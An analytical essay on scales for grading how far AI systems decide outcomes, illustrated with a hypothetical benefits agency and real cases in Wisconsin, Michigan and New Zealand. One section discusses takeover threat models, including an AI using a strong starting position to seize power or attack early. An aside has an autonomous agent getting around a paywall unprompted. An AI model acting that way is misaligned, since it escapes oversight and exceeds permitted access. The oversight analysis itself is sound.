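# Grading AI integration, from advice to autonomous authority

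## What is being graded, and why it might matter

An organisation such as a bank or a government office can use an AI system to advise staff, who then decide for themselves, to draft decisions that an employee signs, or to act without anyone checking first. An integration grade places a given use on this range according to its integration depth, meaning how far the AI system, rather than a person, determines the outcome of a given kind of decision. Engineers have published numbered scales of this sort since the 1970s, and some companies now write their own for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

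### Three arrangements

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month. It has bought a model that reads each application, compares it with payroll records and the eligibility rules, and outputs either an amount to pay or a denial. Real agencies have tried arrangements much like those that follow.

Under *advisory use*, the model's verdict appears on a caseworker's screen beside the file, perhaps with the mismatches highlighted. The caseworker reads the file, decides, and enters the decision. If the model breaks down for a week, claims take longer but go through the same steps. Under *human-approved action*, the model fills in the decision and places it in a queue, and the money or denial letter goes out only after an officer accepts it. Under *unreviewed action*, the money or letter goes out before anyone has examined the claim, and staff see the case only if the claimant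 appeals or an auditor picks it.

The agency could move from one of these to another by changing a software setting and somebody's job description, without changing the model's training or accuracy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate this with an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. A user asks it about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the developer chooses how the user and the agent divide the work. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on request. In a middle version, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge.

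In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a working ExxonMobil system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. They judge it able to run the whole job from a stated goal, but the company has a supervisor approve consequential steps because a badly run repair can corrupt other data systems downstream. ExxonMobil could also have the system recommend repairs for people to carry out, without reassessing what the system can do.

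Among real benefits agencies, the advisory cases are the easiest to recognise. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of automation in American benefits offices, describes tools in Georgia that compare a food-benefit renewal with the existing record and flag possible problems for staff. *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Michigan Advance, 2026) reports that the state's health department has begun using an AI tool to help employees check food-benefit cases line by line before the money goes out. Nevada is harder to place. Its unemployment agency arranged for a tool that recommends rulings on appeals, and officials stress that a person reviews every decision. This counts as advisory use if the referee writes the ruling, but as human-approved action if the referee accepts the one on the screen.

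Wisconsin's unemployment agency trained a model on past claims and used it to score claims that were on hold. The model either lifted the hold, which released the benefits, or left the claim for staff to examine. Ho and colleagues report that it lifted 169,257 holds between December 2020 and June 2021, and that officials said it had denied nobody. So the model approved claims without review, while staff handled any denials. A single grade for the tool would be wrong about either the approvals or the denials, so each kind of decision needs its own grade.

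Unreviewed action does not require a sophisticated model, or any model at all. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, in *Updating automated decision making use in MSD processes*, defines an automated decision as one without substantial human involvement. It automates decisions that follow simple rules, including some that stop a person's benefit, and it excludes generative AI. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, gives an example in *Modernising our processes*. It writes to caregivers 25 working days before a child's eighteenth birthday, and if they do not confirm that the child is still dependent and in education, the child is automatically removed from their payments. Clients are told when a decision was automated, and a person handles any later review, but that review comes after the payment has changed, so the action is still unreviewed.

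### Capability, permission and two kinds of authority

The New Zealand rule has almost no capability but a fair amount of power. People who discuss AI autonomy often confuse capability with power, and overlook two other distinctions as well.

*Capability* is what a system is able to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability tests. Capability is the wrong thing to measure for grading, because a high score would show how well the benefits model could judge 10,000 claims but not who sends the letters.

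*Permission* is what the operator lets the system do. In the agency, for example, it includes whether the model's account can write to the payment database. Under the approach of Zheng, Dong and colleagues, reviewers first assess what a system can do, then allow it to do that much or less. This is sensible policy, but a grader cannot assume that anyone followed it. Ho and colleagues recount that Michigan's labor department deployed an automated system that accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants of fraud, with an error rate of 93 percent. High permission is therefore no evidence of high capability, and the ExxonMobil case shows that a highly capable system can have little permission.

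*Formal authority* is the right to decide, as set by rules, contracts or software settings, and it can be divided. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) ties authority to particular actions, so that one participant may have the right to propose, another to approve and a third to stop the work. An officer in the benefits agency might have the right to reject any single claim but not to halt the model.

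An AI tool can also have formal authority without clear permission, as one did in Wisconsin. The tool had the technical means to release benefits, but federal guidance from January 2021 reserves eligibility determinations, and the analysis of facts behind them, for "merit staff", civil servants hired under merit-based rules. State auditors found it unclear whether the tool met that requirement and recommended that the agency get written assurance from the US Department of Labor. A 2012 federal handbook, however, accepts automated determinations on limited issues where the facts lead to only one conclusion.

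*Effective authority* is actual control over decisions, whoever holds the formal right to make them. Economists call it real authority, after Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). The paper opens with the example of a company whose shareholders have limited control over the board. The top executives may dominate the board, but they often approve whatever the divisions propose.

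Their model explains how this happens without anybody breaking a rule. A superior and a subordinate have to choose a project. The superior learns the facts with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she knows the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If she does not, and he does, her best course is to accept his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. He therefore has effective authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the right to overrule him is hers throughout. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected gain is

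*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is the value of her preferred project and *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, is the share of that value she can expect when he does the choosing. Aghion and Tirole call *α* a congruence parameter. It measures how well his preferences happen to serve hers.

The benefits agency fits this roughly, with the model as the subordinate. Suppose officers must approve all 10,000 claims and have time to look properly into 1,000. Then *E* is 0.1, and since the model always has a verdict ready, *e* is close to 1. The model settles about 9,000 claims. If *α* is 0.95, the agency gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95, or about 96 percent of the value it would get by investigating everything, and the officers' habit of accepting the rest looks quite reasonable. If *α* is 0.6, the figure falls to 64 percent. On the 9,000 unexamined claims the officers do exactly the same thing in both cases;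 only the 1,000 they look into could alert them. (The numbers are invented, and a model's errors need not resemble the preferences of a self-interested employee, but the arithmetic of attention carries over.)

Rubber-stamping is accepting proposals without examining them. In this account it comes from overload or urgency, and even an honest and diligent officer will do it. It usually produces *nominal approval*, which exists on paper but hardly changes which actions go through.

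Control can also move to the system earlier, when it selects what people see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, draws on Aghion and Tirole to argue that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, if the benefits model lists three reasons for denial and leaves out the doctor's letter on page nine, a caseworker may deliberate carefully and still reach the model's verdict. This can happen even when the system only advises, so the lowest of the three arrangements does not guarantee that people are in control.

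For Zheng, Pan and Lan, approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, can ask for further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation or pass it upward. Otherwise, approval may become a formality, and the approver may take the blame for outcomes they could not control.

By its procedure manual, the agency belongs under human-approved action, but in practice 9,000 claims a month go through unread. One of the two main questions about integration grades is whether to score such a case by the manual, by the practice, or somewhere in between, and on what evidence. The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change or reject, will not settle this alone, because it would be low both for officers who read nothing and for careful officers checking an excellent model.

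### Strategic advantage and starting positions

A claimant could be wrongly denied and find nobody accountable for the decision. The larger worry among writers on AI risk is what would happen if a capable system's aims conflicted with those of the people it serves, and how much power it would already have by the time the conflict became serious.

Two terms set the thresholds in that discussion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". Whether an advantage is sufficient depends on the world the system is in. The EA Forum topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

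That gap is the reason for the second term. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala defines a *major strategic advantage* as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious harm on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI could have this advantage without any prospect of ruling the world. It might even have reason to act despite poor odds of success, because if a rival system is also preparing, each month of waiting raises the chance that the rival moves first. A takeover attempted too early could fail and still kill hundreds of millions of people.

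A *starting position* is the access, authority and resources that an AI system already has when a conflict with people would begin. Sotala contrasts the familiar story, in which developers try to keep the system under strict control and it must gather what it needs under their supervision or after escaping, with one in which people have already put it in charge of, say, a major corporation. In the second case, it can use the company's resources freely.

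Ordinary commercial motives could produce the second situation. In an earlier essay, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala argues that firms that hold back from automating risk losing to competitors that automate, and that the danger of malfunction only partly deters firms from automating. Trading firms still trust algorithms with enormous sums, even though the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million to a software glitch in 2012. Another essay in the series describes power gradually shifting to AI systems as they are upgraded and given new responsibilities, until they run large parts of society.

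Formal and effective authority also differ in an intermediate case. A system might officially only advise a corporation, but if its advice has never been wrong, employees may not want to risk their jobs by going against it. Sotala's 2016 essay gives a similar military example, in which operators of missile-defence systems can accept or override the computer's plan but have only seconds to do so. The system in each example has little formal authority, but its starting position could still be strong. Sotala offers these as possible routes, to show that there are several, and does not assign them probabilities.

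As an adviser, the benefits model can read personal files and show text to caseworkers. If it controlled payments without review, at an average of $400 a claim, it could direct up to $4 million a month. That would be serious for the agency but very far from either of the two thresholds. The second main question is which grades change a system's starting position enough to matter at those thresholds. This is hard to answer partly because a system capable of reaching them might be able to acquire the access it lacked, which would make its initial grade less important.

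## The scales in use

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their arms and sensors. Computers had begun to take over parts of this work. For example, an operator could record the movements for unscrewing a nut and have the machine repeat them. Designers therefore had to decide whether the operator or the computer would choose each step, which of them would carry it out, and how much the operator would be told.

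The original table of levels is three pages long, and most later writers use a ten-line version. The table below paraphrases the one that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Its right-hand column shows which levels correspond to advice, approval, veto and unreviewed action.

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
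|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No automation |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Unreviewed action |
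| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Unreviewed action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Unreviewed action |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Unreviewed action |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the benefits agency worked at level 5 and all its officers were off sick, 10,000 claims would wait in the queue. At level 6, each payment would go ahead unless an officer stopped it during a period called the veto window, so all 10,000 payments would go out when the window closed.

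Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what people learn afterwards. If the model paid claims and sent staff a list every night, the agency would be at level 7. If staff had to look up a claim to see what had happened, the agency would be at level 8. The nightly list would help staff find mistakes sooner, but they couldn't stop a payment before it went out at either level.

Published versions differ at the top of the scale. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes level 10 as a computer that acts fully autonomously and informs the human only if it decides to. That is level 9 in the 2000 version.

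### Levels for each function

The ten levels mostly describe how a person and a system choose an action. A system also does work before and after that choice, so Parasuraman and colleagues proposed grading four functions separately, each from low to high. In the benefits agency they would be:

- acquiring information, when the model fetches the application and the payroll records
- analysing it, when the model compares them with the eligibility rules and highlights mismatches
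- choosing an action, when the model arrives at an amount or a denial
- carrying it out, when software sends the money or the letter

Under advisory use, the agency's automation is already high on the first two functions, gathering and analysing information. It may also be high on the last, carrying out the action, since a payment system can send the money as soon as a caseworker enters a decision. Only the choice of action is at a low level, level 4 on the ten-level scale. Moving to human-approved action raises that to level 5, and moving to unreviewed action raises it to level 7 or 8, while the levels for gathering and analysis stay the same. Grading the functions separately is useful in a case like the one where the model leaves the doctor's letter on page nine out of its summary. The omission happens during gathering and analysis, so a grade for the choice alone would not reflect it.

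Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to pick a level for each function by looking first at the effects on people, including workload, grasp of the situation, over-reliance and loss of skill. Designers would then consider the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work and can add new coordination. For instance, a caseworker who used to collect payroll records now has to check whether the model collected the right ones.

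Hasan and colleagues divide autonomy differently, by whether a person or AI agent has the authority to carry out a task, break it into smaller tasks, start new tasks, or change how the team works, including who takes part. On their scale of 0 to 4, a level 0 tool has none of these powers, and a level 1 assistant only makes suggestions. A level 2 agent carries out the tasks it receives. A level 3 agent can also break up the work and start subtasks within its assignment, though people still approve critical decisions. A level 4 agent has all four powers, and people supervise it.

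They then match these levels to the older scale as a guide to interpretation. Their level 1 corresponds to the older levels 2 to 4, level 2 to levels 5 and 6, level 3 to levels 6 and 7, and level 4 to levels 8 to 10. The match fails for the benefits model. If it pays claims and staff find out only by asking, it is at level 8 on the older scale, which should make it a level 4 agent. But it can only process the claims that arrive, and cannot start a different kind of task or reorganise the office. Its powers therefore put it at level 2. The breadth of a system's powers does not determine whether people review or approve its actions.

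### What the user can still do

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each of their five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What control the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Runs the whole job; the agent helps on request, and any action it proposes waits for approval |
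| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and the agent's work directly, divides up the tasks, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comments, requests changes, pauses the agent or has it redo steps; may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Lists in advance the actions that need consent, removes obstacles, and accepts or rejects consequential actions |
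| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads activity logs and can switch the agent off |

Their research example shows how the roles differ. When a level 2 agent finds a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides whether to get the article or skip it. A level 4 agent asks for a password and carries on without the article if it doesn't get one. A level 5 agent finds a way around the paywall by itself. At the end, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent chooses a short bulleted format and asks the user to confirm it.

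The name "approver" for the level 4 user can mislead a grader, because level 1 also involves approval. At level 1, the user runs the job and the agent needs consent to carry out any of its own suggestions. At level 4, the agent consults the approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The benefits officer who accepts or rejects finished decisions is closer to level 4, because the model has done all the planning and every payment is consequential. Still, a grader who considered only whether each action waits for consent could defend level 1.

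Feng and colleagues define the "user" as anyone or anything that makes the initial request, so the user may also be another AI agent. An agent could therefore be at level 4, where an approver signs off every consequential action, without any human being involved. To judge integration depth, a grader has to find out who or what the approver is.

Autonomy on this scale is also separate from the range of things an agent can do, which Feng and colleagues call agency. An agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but whose only tool is a calculator, has high autonomy and low agency. One that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

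#### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose applying the levels through *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would be a digital document setting the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at, say, level 3 and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests. It would issue the certificate if the agent behaved as described, and otherwise ask for a new version of the agent or the case. Other developers and other agents could look up the certificate using the agent's identifier. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again.

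One purpose of certificates is to direct safety testing. Evaluators might concentrate on long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and on how agents at levels 2 and 3 decide when to ask for help. Certificates could also correct an error in safety rules based only on what an agent achieves unaided. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself, and another can do so after a user clicks to approve. Feng and colleagues argue that the two are about equally risky, although only the first would pass a test of unaided success.

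One proposed way to find an agent's level is an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, evaluators run the tasks again with a standby user who gives the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approvals and rejections. They add more help in each round until the agent succeeds. The user's log of that help determines the level. Since a level 1 agent would need five rounds, evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect.

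This procedure could badly misgrade an unreliable system. Michigan's error-prone fraud-detection software would fail the first round, so evaluators would add human help until it passed and then assign it a lower level. That level would reflect how much help the software needed, but grading a deployment requires knowing how much help it gets. Feng and colleagues say tests should measure the involvement an agent requests, which works for an agent built to stop and ask but not for one that continues without asking and makes mistakes.

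#### Roles for the AI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has a similar scale, but it names the AI's role instead of the person's. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool that handles minor parts of a task under the person's full control. At level 2 it is a consultant that does a substantial part of the work, but only when someone calls on it. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while the person gives guidance or does some subtasks. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

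The word "consultant" therefore has nearly opposite meanings on the two scales. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that advises the person in charge, while Feng and colleagues use it for a user who gives an opinion when asked by an agent that is mostly running the job.

The scales also treat capability differently. Morris and colleagues pair each role with the degree of AI capability that would make it feasible, although they add that a less autonomous role may remain the better choice for some tasks. Feng and colleagues answer that highly capable models make effective agents at every level, including the lowest. The pairing is reasonable in a framework about progress towards general AI, but it is a hazard when grading a deployment because it brings capability back into the grade. Also, none of Morris and colleagues' roles depends on whether a person must approve an action before it takes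 effect, which is the main thing for an agency to find out when choosing between a queue and automatic payment.

### Scales for organisations

A bank or a government office may have dozens of AI systems and want a single score for each, or for the whole organisation. Two scales from 2026 attempt to provide this, but a high score is a warning on one and a sign of progress on the other.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a risk score for AI agents at financial institutions. Part of it is a five-point measure of human oversight:

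| Score | Oversight |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person must approve every action |
| 2 | A person may intervene, but actions go ahead after a time limit |
| 3 | A person reviews combined logs of actions every day |
| 4 | The agent passes exceptions to people; nobody reviews routine actions |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions |

The lowest level on this scale is for systems that need human approval to act, so systems that only advise have no level. A separate impact score, from 1 to 10, covers advice. An agent whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker gets a 5. An agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation gets a 10, so human confirmation affects both the level and the impact score.

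The scale easily accommodates some arrangements that other scales handle awkwardly. Wisconsin's unemployment tool, which released some held claims and left the rest for staff, matches the description of level 4 almost word for word.

The two numbers combine in the formula

*R* = 0.6(*I* × *A*) + 0.4*T*

where *I* is impact, *A* is the oversight score and *T* measures the agent's tools. Each tool adds between 0.5, for reading internal data, and 5, for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer, and *T* cannot go above 20. The cap stops a harmless agent with a great many tools from looking dangerous. In the authors' simulated inventory of 17 agents, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2, whereas simply adding up its tools would have given it 32. An agent with *R* of 28.5 or more is in the top risk tier, and one below 15.2 is in the lowest.

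Requiring approval lowers an agent's score sharply. An agent that needs approval for each action has *A* = 1, so it can score at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the lowest tier whatever it controls. One agent in the inventory executes trades without review and scores 35.2. With an approval step and no other change, it would score 11.2. Agents in the top tier must pass tests against malicious instructions hidden in their inputs and supply at least 500 samples of their reasoning, while those in the lowest face only a check on the distribution of their outputs. If staff at the bank approved trades as a formality, the trading agent would get light testing and hardly any human scrutiny. Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate their method only with simulated agents, so it is unknown whether staff at a real bank would agree on the oversight scores.

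The other scale, from *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026), is meant for investors and managers who want to estimate how much value a company could gain from AI. One of its six dimensions, the Decision Automation Rate, is based on four survey questions about what share of recurring decisions the company has handed to AI, how it governs its decision models, whether those models can decide in real time, and how many departments use them. Each answer earns 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 points, and the score is the average.

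The first question mixes the share of decisions that involve AI with the degree of control AI has over them. A company gets 5 points if AI recommends 10 to 30 percent of decisions and people must approve them, 7 if 30 to 55 percent are automatic but open to override, and 9 if more than 55 percent are fully automatic, with people reviewing only exceptions. None of these answers fits the benefits agency, where the model recommends a decision on every claim and an officer must approve each one. The 5-point answer is the closest.

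Suppose the agency tests its model for bias before deployment (5 points), processes claims in overnight batches (1 point) and uses AI in a single department (3 points). With human approval, it scores 3.5 overall. If it dropped approval and paid every claim automatically, it would score 4.5. Dropping approval is the change that matters most to claimants, but it raises the score by one point, and better governance would also raise the score.

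Barr's rules for evidence can remove even that difference. An answer worth 7 or more counts as 5 without supporting documents, so the agency that pays everything automatically but cannot document it would score 3.5, the same as before. The scoring rubric elsewhere in the paper uses different cut-offs, giving 5 points for AI recommendations on 20 to 40 percent of decisions and 9 points only above 60 percent automation.

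Barr acknowledges that nobody has yet established whether independent raters would reach the same scores. Barr also estimates that public sources settle only 40 to 55 percent of the scoring range for decision automation, because companies seldom disclose how many decisions run without a person. The delivery company UPS and the hospital chain HCA Healthcare each score 4.0. UPS's score reflects its use of AI in routing, pricing and network planning. HCA's reflects its use of AI for staffing and for predicting sepsis, though its pricing is manual. A doctor would ordinarily still decide the treatment after a prediction of sepsis. The index may be useful as a rough measure of how widely companies use AI in decisions, but it is a poor guide to who makes any particular decision.

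### Where developers draw the lines

Workers have views about these levels too. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft how much autonomy they would accept from AI in different parts of their jobs. The researchers used a five-level scale adapted from one that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995:

1. The AI has no role.
2. The AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
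3. The AI produces the work, which takes effect only after the developer signs off.
4. The AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto.
5. The AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

They preferred one grade per task to separate grades for the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues because it made very different tasks easier to compare. The steps that interested them most were from level 2 to 3, where the AI starts producing the work itself, and from level 3 to 4, where the developer's approval becomes optional.

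A survey emailed to 8,000 developers drew 1,193 replies. This fell to 448 after the removal of incomplete or careless replies, people with no AI experience, and 412 people whose written answers had no real content. Each developer rated how valuable and demanding tasks were, how much they identified with them, and how accountable they felt for the result. The developers then described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle.

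The researchers divided the answers into 1,535 responses about particular tasks. Three language models from different companies independently followed fixed rules to assign each response the highest level the participant would tolerate, and the researchers used the majority rating. Two researchers separately coded the answers of 67 participants, and their ratings closely matched the models' and each other's.

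The typical answer was level 3, and 74 percent of responses were at that level or below. Another 10 percent accepted AI decisions with an optional veto, and 16 percent accepted full automation. The 74 percent figure slightly overstates support for human control, because about 8 percent of all responses fell between two levels and the researchers counted each at the lower one.

The level respondents accepted varied considerably with the kind of work. The median response was level 3 for writing code, testing and running infrastructure, and level 2 for design and planning and for work such as mentoring and communication. Compared with coding, the odds of accepting a higher level were 58 percent lower for design and planning, 67 percent lower for the mentoring and communication group, and 67 percent higher for testing, code review and security, where checking is already part of the job.

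Different attitudes were associated with each step. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, with 18 percent lower odds for each standard deviation of felt accountability. One wrote that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Once AI was producing the work, accountability no longer made a clear difference to whether they would give up their sign-off. The odds of giving it up were 22 percent lower for tasks they identified with more strongly and 20 percent higher for more demanding tasks, again per standard deviation. The odds were also 29 percent higher for developers with more AI experience and 46 percent higher for those with more tolerance for risk.

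These are fairly weak associations. All the measured factors together explained about 10 percent of the variation at the first step and 7 percent at the second. Adding stable differences between individuals, whatever their causes, raised the share explained to more than half. The developers all worked for one company that is enthusiastic about AI, and they described what they wanted, which may not match what users of coding agents do.

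The result for demanding tasks still matters to graders because, if it holds outside software, the people with the hardest approval work are the most likely to want to stop doing it. An officer facing 10,000 claims a month may welcome a setting that makes approval optional, or may already treat approval as optional.

### Grading the benefits agency

The table below grades the agency under four arrangements, in this order: the advisory one, the human-approved one, one in which the agency holds each decision for 48 hours so that an officer can stop it, and the unreviewed one.

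| Scale | Advice | Approval | 48-hour veto | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of automation (1–10) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Roles of the user (1–5) | 1 | 4 | No clear place | 5 |
| Roles of the AI (0–5) | 2 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| Developer study (1–5) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Powers of the agent (0–4) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Oversight at financial institutions (1–5) | None | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Decision Automation Rate (1–9) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

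Some of these grades are debatable, particularly on the two scales of roles. The veto does not clearly fit any of the user roles, because a level 4 user responds when the agent asks, and a level 5 user can only shut the whole agent down. Neither role describes an officer who can stop one payment out of 10,000. The grades for the Decision Automation Rate assume that the agency can document its answers.

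The scales differ most in where they place approval. It is the least autonomous arrangement on the oversight scale for financial institutions, the middle one in the developer study, and the second most autonomous on the scale of user roles. This is partly because the scales were designed with different systems in mind. Narayanan and Nagaraj were grading agents that act, so they needed no level below approval. Feng and colleagues were thinking of agents that people work with for hours, and only accepting or rejecting the result is a small role for someone used to editing an agent's plan.

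All these grades are based on the agency's procedure manual. If the agency were graded on the 9,000 claims a month that go through unread, it would belong in or near the right-hand column. That would move it three levels on the ten-level scale and one level on the scale of user roles, but from the bottom to the top of the oversight scale. With an impact of 10, and with tools that read internal files, read outside payroll data and make irreversible payments, the agency's model has a risk score of 8.6 if approval is real and 32.6 if nobody reviews anything. The first score is in the lowest risk tier and the second is in the highest. None of the scales includes a method for choosing a column when people read only some of the claims.

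Some researchers reject numbered levels, and people who accept them can misunderstand each other because the same number means different things on different scales. Suppose a government's purchasing rules banned AI systems "above level 4". On the ten-level scale, the benefits agency could use its model only for advice. On the scale of user roles, the model could do all the work, with an officer approving each payment. On the developer-study scale, it could pay claims unless somebody objected in time, and on the oversight scale for financial institutions, it could pay routine claims with no review. On Hasan and colleagues' scale, where 4 is the highest level, the rule would ban nothing.

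## What the scales miss and what to record instead

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US military abandon levels of autonomy, which its branches had spent a good deal of money defining for drones and other unmanned vehicles. The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. The task force wanted more autonomy in the field, but it thought levels drew designers' attention to the machine and away from the people working with it. A drone might rank high on a scale of autonomy while 170 people supported a single combat air patrol.

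The argument resumed in 2018, when the engineer David Kaber published a qualified defence of levels and other specialists replied in the same journal issue. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, were among the least persuaded. They noted that Kaber considered levels imprecise but useful, and the best thing researchers had to offer designers. They replied that it was time, after 65 years, to consider abandoning the idea.

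### One number for several functions

A drone can fly itself along a planned route while a person aims its camera. The task force pointed out that such a system operates at more than one level at once, so a single number is wrong for part of it.

Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had started with strict definitions of levels of cockpit automation. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations cannot all be ranked from low to high. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination without naming a level. Levels can also leave out functions. The levels for self-driving cars published by the engineering body SAE International exclude automatic emergency braking, so a car's level does not show whether it can brake without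 the driver's approval.

The usual reply is to grade each function separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000. Mica Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* does this with a grid of functions and levels of autonomy, so one system can have several levels. The scale in the Microsoft developer study draws on Endsley's work.

Jamieson and Skraaning warn that if researchers define separate scales for each function and circumstance, they come close to describing every situation individually and lose the general predictions that would help a designer. This is a serious problem for an engineer who wants to know what will happen if she automates one more step, but less of one for a grader, whose job is to describe a particular situation. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, summarises a similar complaint from the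 engineer Missy Cummings, who thought levels were useless for design beyond classifying systems, which is what a grader needs them for.

A grader may not need all four functions either. At the benefits agency, the model left a doctor's letter out of its summary before it proposed anything. Noting who selects the evidence, as well as who proposes the decision, would be enough to show where such an omission could happen.

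### The assigned role and the actual influence

The agency is at level 5 of the ten-level scale whether its officer studies every claim or none, because approval is the officer's job in both cases. The level describes that job, not how many bad claims the officer stops.

A grader might still be able to predict from the level how well people will handle the system's failures. Christopher Wickens and other researchers argue for a pattern they call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. With more automation, routine work goes better and people have less to do, but performance drops further when the automation fails because people have lost track of what is going on. In 2014 some of these researchers combined 18 experiments and found this pattern. If it held in every workplace, a grader could infer from a high level that people would probably handle failures badly.

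Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. For those four, they examined the rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance. The correlation is 1 if performance always improves with more automation, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. The four results were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1. They later reported an experiment of their own, in which crews of licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant with different amounts of automated help, and again found no support for the lumberjack effect.

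*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) argues in reply that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automated system itself. In the experiment, the automated system helped operators follow procedures, and the failure was a valve in the plant that would not close. The experiment also measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew what the readings were. It had eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern. The paper concludes that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces is still an open question.

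Endsley accepts a related claim, which she calls the automation conundrum. In *From Here to Autonomy*, she writes that the more automation a system has and the more reliable it becomes, the less aware its human overseers are and the less able they are to take over. If she is right, improving the benefits model could make its reviewers worse. But a grader can't work out from this, or from the agency's level, how many errors the officers miss, and needs a measurement from the office itself.

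A level also does not specify who is responsible. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* includes this among the criticisms Kaber discussed in 2018. The benefits agency's level would be the same no matter who was held responsible for a wrongful denial.

### Levels that change during the work

The Defense Science Board's task force objected that autonomy levels encourage people to assign a vehicle one level for a whole mission. In practice, people and software exchange roles between take-off, the main task and landing, and again when something unexpected happens.

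The best defence of the ten-level scale is that Thomas Sheridan's levels, on which it is based, were meant as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment, not as a rating of the product. The task force itself argued that later users had misread them. On this reading, a system's level can change during the day without counting against the scale, but a grade needs a time or a condition attached.

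For example, suppose the benefits agency requires an officer's approval but automatically releases any claim that has waited 20 days. In a quiet month, officers might decide all 10,000 claims. In a busy month, they might decide 7,500, and the other 2,500 would be released automatically. "Level 5" describes the first month accurately but the second badly. A grader should record the 20-day rule, how many claims officers decided, and how many were released automatically.

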